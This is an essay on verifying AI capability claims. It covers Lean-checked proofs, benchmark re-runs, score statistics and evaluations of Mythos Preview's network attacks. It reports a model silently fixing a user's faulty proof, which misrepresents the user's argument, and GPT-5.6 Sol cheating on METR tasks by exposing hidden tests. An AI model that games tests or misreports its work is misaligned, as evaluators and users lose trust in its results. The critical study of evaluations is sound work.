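In a school-level example, a user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but anyone who took this as a check of the original proof would have wrongly believed that proof was valid.

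This can easily happen when a model keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument has a gap, the quickest way to get the code accepted may be to fix the gap there and leave the paper unchanged.

Their first example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function F on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) with an average of zero. The operator N takes a function's rate of change in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how rough N⁻¹F can be. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F and its derivatives up to order m reach. Then the two versions are:

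Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker, because it needs control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both versions split F into waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers, and |k| measures how fast the wave oscillates. Undoing N means dividing each wave by a number that may be very small, which can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by a further factor of about (1 + |k|)ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Multiplying these three factors gives 1/(1 + |k|)³, and the sum over all pairs of whole numbers is finite because the exponent is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses an exponent of 4 instead, which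 requires F to have m + 5 bounded derivatives.

This step of the paper's argument for Lemma 8.6 is therefore sound, and the paper's estimate is true, although the Lean code proves only a weaker one. The main theorem is unaffected because its Lean proof needs only the weaker estimate. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in further work and assumes that a computer has checked the paper's estimate.

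The second example is more substantial. At one point the paper has to bound an effect of the fluid's pressure far from the centre. Its bound depends on the size of the velocity there, while the bound in Lean also depends on how fast the velocity changes from place to place, and the paper's bound can't be derived from the Lean one. The paper also relies on a theorem cited from elsewhere, which the Lean proof avoids by arguing indirectly from simpler facts. The paper's argument could therefore have a gap here even though Lean accepted the code.

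Bastounis and colleagues don't claim to have found such a gap. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task that no computer program can always perform. This result limits methods meant to work for every possible text, but a person can still compare one paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did this with some help from GPT-6 Astra, which found each of the two discrepancies in a little over three minutes.

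OpenAI described its code as "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper. This description is accurate if it refers only to the main theorems. But Lemma 8.6 is also a result in the paper, and a reader who sees the phrase next to a Lean certificate may well think that the certificate covers the whole text. Bastounis and colleagues sensibly recommend trusting the theorem and sending the paper through ordinary peer review.

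### Yang–Mills: a proof that only five people could read

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had shown that the full theory makes mathematical sense without approximations. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that it does, and that it has a "mass gap", which would rule out massless particles in the theory.

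On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the first part and the existence of related theories, including quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. According to the announcement, quoted in Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a written Yang–Mills proof was ready on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October. OpenAI released neither. It had asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form a group to examine the work first. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the four physicists he recruited: Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. They received a text of 1,147 pages.

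The core set for this claim had five members because OpenAI and Gross decided who would see the evidence. AGMAI called for the immediate release of the details.

On 10 November the five-member committee declared itself satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, which carries a report from The Economist, the members had checked that the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem. People have to do this check because Lean can't. They published about a million lines of code but withheld the 1,147 pages, which, they wrote, "we do not claim to fully understand". Their approval therefore rested mainly on comparing statements, which other specialists could also have done if they had had the code.

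Once the code was public, specialists began to argue about the statement. Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who has long criticised exaggerated claims in physics, points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes one kind of existence proof. A proof that builds ever finer approximations and shows that some of them must converge doesn't qualify unless it also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind and doesn't solve half of the Millennium problem.

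The people who disagree with Woit should be taken seriously. Jaffe and Witten wrote the official description of the problem, Jaffe was on the committee that approved the proof, and Witten called it a "very important milestone". But a result can be a milestone without meeting the terms of the prize, and Woit quotes Jaffe and Witten's own text in his argument. A reader who can't judge the physics could reasonably conclude that OpenAI has proved something significant, but that it is still disputed whether this is the first part of the problem.

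Late in November the committee released the full text in response to what it called "a good deal of controversy". Its members said they had thought it their duty to check an important claim before distributing it. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so for a month the secrecy only prevented knowledgeable people from challenging it. OpenAI had advertised a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Woit considers this description simply false, because the theory in the text has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. The committee has published assessments of this material and of the work on quantum chromodynamics, but he calls both highly incomplete.

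### The Riemann Hypothesis: certified in a day

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a Lean library of 17 million lines and a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof. He did not publish a readable version of the proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* said the checks would probably take weeks.

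Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published on 21 November, certified both the statement and the proof. According to that text, the wider community did the work, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which some newspapers credited with the check, endorsed the statement. The community applied four criteria from a 12 November post on Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project. The criteria were published eight days before the proof, so nobody could have chosen them to suit it.

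The first criterion is that the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge proved the version in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is one half. It has to exclude 1 because every function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it normally has none. It takes an expert to see that details like this are harmless. Loeffler and Stoll also used the same body of theory to prove a classical theorem about primes. This is indirect evidence that the definitions are right, because a badly wrong one would probably have prevented that proof.

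The second criterion is that the library compiles. Dozens of people reported re-running the compilation on their own machines, and said that each run succeeded and produced the same raw proof file.

The third is that the code proves the statement it is supposed to prove. In a library of 17 million lines, somebody could hide a redefinition that changes what the final theorem means. So the community wrote a short separate file that contains only the Riemann Hypothesis and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and the comparison function of a program called con-leche, both found that the theorem in Alpöge's library was identical to the one in this file.

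The fourth is that the proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did con-leche, another checker called con-ron, and several more written by outsiders in different programming languages. The checkers worked from an exported copy containing only the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Con-leche and con-ron also come with formal proofs, based on ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a false proof, which addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed.

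Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected many of the results. A Japanese report on HeadTopics, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), says he compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Two independent checkers accepted the proof, nanoda in under 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, at first stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, but it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. He also confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms.

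Agreement among several checkers is stronger evidence here than agreement among as many human experts usually would be, because programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to contain the same bug. The checkers all share the statement in Mathlib, so the first and third criteria are especially important. Outsiders have probably confirmed few other mathematical results this thoroughly in so short a time.

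A second proof of the hypothesis shows how unusual this was. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, when Understanding AI described both proofs.

### What the checks left open

Alpöge and Buckmaster published a new proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations on the same day that Alpöge released the Riemann proof. It is stronger than OpenAI's because it needs no outside force. Tao describes the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer builds an approximate solution that blows up, and the mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Such a proof depends on a numerical certificate, which is the data and error bounds that show the approximation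 is good enough. Outsiders need both the certificate and the argument to repeat the whole check. The proof has a Lean formalisation, and Tao finds the strategy broadly clear, but he thinks the paper needs more work before it is a properly written proof.

He ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested of the three results announced that day (another was a blow-up for the Euler equations without an outside force, which already has a readable paper). From a very early look, the proof seems to draw on the full power of modern number theory. Alpöge says the written version is an unreadable, machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. In a footnote to his note, he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Mathematicians, nearly all of whom already believed the hypothesis, now know that it is true but don't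 yet know why. Their best hope of finding out may be to question the proof's human author.

The Clay Institute awards a prize only if a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. So no proof announced in September or November 2026 can win a prize before the autumn of 2028. On 20 November the institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules don't mention Lean, and it's unclear whether mathematicians can generally accept a proof that none of them understands.

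The main question for a capability claim is how much Claude did unaided, which is separate from whether the proof is correct. Alpöge says that he chose the direction. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a tool from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he found a replacement, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also highlights this contribution. Serious work ran from 6 October to 16 November, and Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

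Alpöge's account is generous and quite specific, and his admission that he doesn't understand parts of the proof makes it more believable, because he could hardly have supplied those parts himself. But it is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. He did not say which version of Claude he used, and Tao refers to it only as an internal model. Outsiders would need the transcripts from the six weeks, or access to the model and another hard problem, to learn what the model can do without Alpöge.

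## Why do independent test scores differ from the developer's?

A test score depends on how someone runs the test, and no program can certify it the way Lean certifies a proof. An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer may have caught an exaggeration, or may have given the model less time, different software or different questions. On at least one well-known test, independent scores usually agree with the developer's, although disputes attract attention.

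Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, compared published scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
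| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Epoch divided each gap by its standard error and looked for ratios above about 2, which chance produces less than 5% of the time. For GPT-5 the ratio was 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. No model's ratio was above 1 in either direction. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

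The data support the slightly weaker conclusion that gross exaggeration by these companies on this test is unlikely, but they can't rule out small, regular exaggeration. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a developer could overstate its score by five points and still pass. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch's, though the average excess across all seven is only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. (Mistral published no GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's, which Mistral had endorsed.)

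Testers also have few choices to make when running GPQA, since the model just reads a question and picks an answer. Scores can differ much more on tests where a model works for hours, uses tools or has to remember what it did earlier.

### o3 on FrontierMath: compute, problems and ownership

In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that its model o3 had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics that Epoch had built with more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025, according to Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025).

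Epoch offered three possible reasons, quoted by the news site BusinessGhana. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (also called a harness). It may have let the model use more computing power while answering, for example by reasoning for longer or by submitting the most common answer from many attempts. Or it may have used different problems, since an earlier edition of the test had 180 and Epoch's had 290. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If OpenAI's figure came from the 180 problems, the model got about 45 right, compared with about 29 of 290 in Epoch's test. The difference between those two rates is about four times its standard error.

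The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had optimised the released o3 for real-world use and speed, unlike the version it showed in December, according to Candid.Technology. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch's. So there's no sign that OpenAI made up its 25% score, but customers who expected the released model to match it would have been disappointed. Only OpenAI could test each cause separately, because only it had the December model.

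OpenAI could run the test itself because it had paid for the problems. Its funding became public only when it announced o3's record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions to all but 50, a set Epoch was still completing. Epoch could publish tests of any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as its sponsor. Epoch asked for this before launching the test in November 2024 and got an answer before the o3 announcement, but even then it didn't mention who owned the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known that an AI company was paying.

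Access to the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them. The 50 withheld solutions allow a check, because a model that had learned the other answers should do worse on those 50. But for a model that really solves 25% of such problems, the difference between its scores on the 50 and the other 250 has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

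### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, also tested the model itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores as 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another.

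The harnesses differ in what information the model can retain. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a developer has designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

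OpenAI had argued for this kind of test in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

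Astra scored 62.7% when it played through the same minimal interface as other companies' models, and 99.9% when it played with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. Somebody choosing between models needs the first score because it is comparable with other models' scores, but a customer who will use Astra in OpenAI's own products may care more about the second. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

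Neither harness measures the model alone. The Standard harness removes a kind of memory that OpenAI trains its models to use, and the Provider Adapter adds software that OpenAI also made. The software affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did here. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

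Many readers saw a comparison that mixed results from two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the 99.9% as a trick. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but ARC Prize documents both harnesses in an open repository. Rivals do lack OpenAI's memory features, but they can build their own.

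### GPT-5.6 Sol: does cheating count?

Sometimes a single tester gets very different figures from the same runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day and records how often it succeeds. METR then works out the time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model would succeed half the time.

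Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task Sol packed code into its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with these attempts:

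| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting every cheat as a failure probably understates what Sol could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the ones that show where a strong model starts to fail. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were meant to take 16 hours or more.

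METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying instead on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared with it.

In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update's new tasks include some that are much longer and more open-ended. In one task, models design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers score the designs, and they found none of them useful. The longer tasks make up for the earlier shortage of long tasks, but scoring the open-ended ones requires human judgment, and another group of researchers might judge differently.

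### SWE-bench: what if the questions are wrong?

Outsiders and developers can also agree on a misleading score when the test itself is faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a real problem report from an open-source Python project and has to fix the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released this set of 500 problems in August 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates, and it became a standard part of launch announcements.

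OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests required details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one test looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 26 cases the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One of these problems came from a human fix for three separate bugs but described only one.

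Those 82 problems are about 16% of the set. If they were all impossible, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the problem didn't make clear, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name in training from the project's later release notes.

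Models may have seen the test material in training, which researchers call contamination. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, and re-running the same questions would reproduce both errors.

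OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. It reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed many of them. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

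A developer that audits the tests it competes on has an obvious interest in the result. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that its own model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores. In the later audit, the engineers picked weak tests, which inflate scores, as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. The cheaper AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%, so it was worse at finding these faults. But OpenAI's main findings are quite credible, because it was criticising a test it had created and another it had recommended, and it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that any programmer can inspect.

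### How large a gap could be chance?

Scores vary by chance even when the questions are sound and both sides use the same harness. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by a researcher at Anthropic, sets out the statistics. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

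√(p(1 − p) / n)

FrontierMath's hardest tier now has 43 problems. For a score of 50%, the formula gives √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 35% to 65%. An outsider who wrote 43 new problems of equal difficulty and got 40% would not have contradicted the developer. To halve the error, testers need four times as many problems. (The Larkfield model's fall from 30 correct answers to 11 is about four standard errors.)

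Re-running a test on the same 43 problems removes the variation due to the choice of problems, but the model's answers may still change from one attempt to the next. In Miller's example, a model's chance of solving each question is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The difference between two runs of that model on 43 such questions, with one attempt at each, would have a standard error of nearly 9 points. Real models usually vary less, because they solve some problems every time and others never. Still, *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing test results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers can reduce this variation by averaging several attempts at each question; in Miller's example, four attempts per question halve the variance.

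Testing two models on the same problems gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than testing them on separate sets. Suppose model A solves 28 of 43 problems and model B solves 20, a difference of 18.6 percentage points. If they had been tested on separate sets of 43 problems, the standard error of that difference would be 10.5 points and the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 39, so A might be no better than B.

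Now suppose that they worked on the same set. Both solved 19 problems and both failed 14, so these 33 problems don't help to separate the models. A alone solved nine and B alone solved one. The standard error of the difference is now 6.8 points and the interval runs from about 5 to 32, so A is probably better. The scores haven't changed, but the second calculation leaves out the luck that affected both models equally, such as a set with unusually many easy problems. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference, where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a question, is

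(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)) / n

The covariance term, Cov(s_A, s_B), is large when both models fail on the same problems. When they fail on different problems, it is close to zero, and pairing their scores by problem barely improves the precision of the comparison.

Published standard errors are often too small. Some tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so the questions don't count as independent evidence. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Evan Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software understates standard errors by 40% to 60%.

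Ranking several models can also produce false differences, because it involves many comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level would still produce at least one false difference more than half the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about their order held up only when the analysis accounted for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions.

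### Who should hold the questions?

Contamination is the main argument for keeping test questions private. If a model has never seen the questions, it can't have memorised the answers, and its developer will find it harder to tune the model to the test. But secrecy also makes faults in the test harder to find. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench because they could read the tasks, and outsiders can't inspect a private set in the same way. Private questions may also not stay private for long, because a tester who uses a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there.

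The owner of the test questions may also have an interest in which models do well. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) discusses Scale AI, which sells training data and publishes rankings based on its own private tests. Its website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was ranking their models. Such a company could please a client by choosing questions that suit the client's model. It could also favour the client unintentionally if the same experts write the training examples and later judge the answers.

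Bansal and Maini simulated this second possibility, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for the experts at two rival companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies on 805 new queries. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own only 51% of the time.

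The two judges clearly disagreed, but the experiment doesn't show which of them was biased. Claude may have favoured its own student, or the student may have been better and GPT-4o may have marked it down. The judges were also models, and human experts may behave differently. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Their evidence therefore supports their recommendation to require disclosure of such business relationships, but it doesn't show that any particular ranking is wrong.

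The company that paid for FrontierMath's problems could see most of the answers, although competitors and the public couldn't see the problems. Readers of a score therefore need to know who has access to the test as well as whether its questions are secret.

### What should a re-run report?

A re-run is informative if a reader can tell why its result might differ from the developer's. Testers should report the exact model version and test date, since the o3 that Epoch tested was not the December version. They should also describe the harness, including what information the model could retain, how much computing power it could use, how many attempts it had at each question, and how they combined those attempts.

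The tester should first show that the set-up works. Before the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, compared models on SWE-bench Pro, it used OpenAI's own programming agent to reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also lists the hardware, which can affect results on coding tests, and mentions faults the team fixed in the testing software. Weber's critics used this kind of calibration against the experimenter's regress.

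The report should name the edition of the test and any questions the tester left out. For some time OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 problems, while Anthropic used all 500 for several of its models. A model that scored 80% on the 477 and failed the other 23 would score about 76% on the full set. The report should also state the scoring rules, and where a reasonable person could choose a different rule, as with Sol's cheating, the tester should give the result under each.

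Results for each question are more useful than an average because they let others compare two models question by question, account for related questions, and recalculate the score if some questions turn out to be faulty. If the questions must stay secret, the tester can still publish each pass or failure under a code number.

Finally, the report should disclose who paid for the test, who has seen the answers, and whether the developer could change or block publication. METR noted at the start of its post on Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

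## What happens when a claim can be tested only by a costly experiment?

Dozens of people re-ran the Lean check of the Riemann proof on their own computers within about a day. Testing a claim about an effect in the world takes much more work. Researchers who want to find out whether a model helps novices do laboratory work have to equip a laboratory, recruit volunteers and get an ethics board's approval. A second group that wants to confirm the answer has to pay for all of it again. Testers who want to find out whether a model can take over a computer network need an expendable practice network, and often the developer's permission to use a model that the public can't. Such studies can take months, and developers release new models in the meantime.

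### Mythos Preview: thousands of flaws and a practice network

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and launched Project Glasswing, an effort to use the model to secure important software. Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers don't know about. It said that many were critical and that every major operating system and web browser had some. On the same day Anthropic's own security research team called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

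A single flaw is fairly easy to confirm. The software's maintainers can try to reproduce it, and if they then issue a fix, outsiders have good evidence that it was real. The total number of flaws is harder to check, because Anthropic gave technical details for only some of them and couldn't responsibly publish the rest while attackers could still use them. Anyone who read the announcement in April therefore had to trust Anthropic's count of "thousands" and its judgment of how many were critical.

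The AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and tested a related claim, that it can carry out attacks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It passed more than 85% of the easier "apprentice" exercises, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

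The second kind of test, called "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it at all. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

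Models that perform similarly on short exercises can differ a great deal on a long chain of steps, because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a model has to get all 32 steps right and has the same chance of success at each. At 96% per step it would finish 27% of its attempts, and at 90% it would finish only 3%. In a real attack a model can retry a step or find another route, but the calculation still shows why the institute built a long simulation as well as short exercises.

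Three successes in ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do it, but they give only a rough estimate of how often, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed 6 of 10 attempts, as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The difference could easily be due to chance. If two equally good versions made ten attempts each and completed nine in total, the nine would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 in 37% of cases. The institute's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is about attacks on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of progress. The first version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

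Testers know exactly what is in a simulated network and can give every model the same task. But the institute's networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked some common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

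The simulation could also understate what the model can do. The institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while performance was still improving, and expected that more tokens would have produced better results. The first version's failure at Cooling Tower revealed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later substantially exceeded the new trend. It was unclear whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

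### Could a smaller model have found the same flaws?

When Anthropic has described a flaw in detail, outsiders can run a different kind of check without access to Mythos Preview. They can give the faulty code to a public model, perhaps a much smaller one, and see whether it detects the flaw. If it does, the flaw is still real, but it is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview can do something other models can't.

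The result depends heavily on what code the outsider shows the smaller model. Anthropic's claim is about finding flaws in large programs, where almost all of the code is sound. Someone who copies out the one faulty function and asks what is wrong with it has already done most of the searching. A fairer comparison would give the smaller model the whole program, or at least include many sound functions and count the false alarms.

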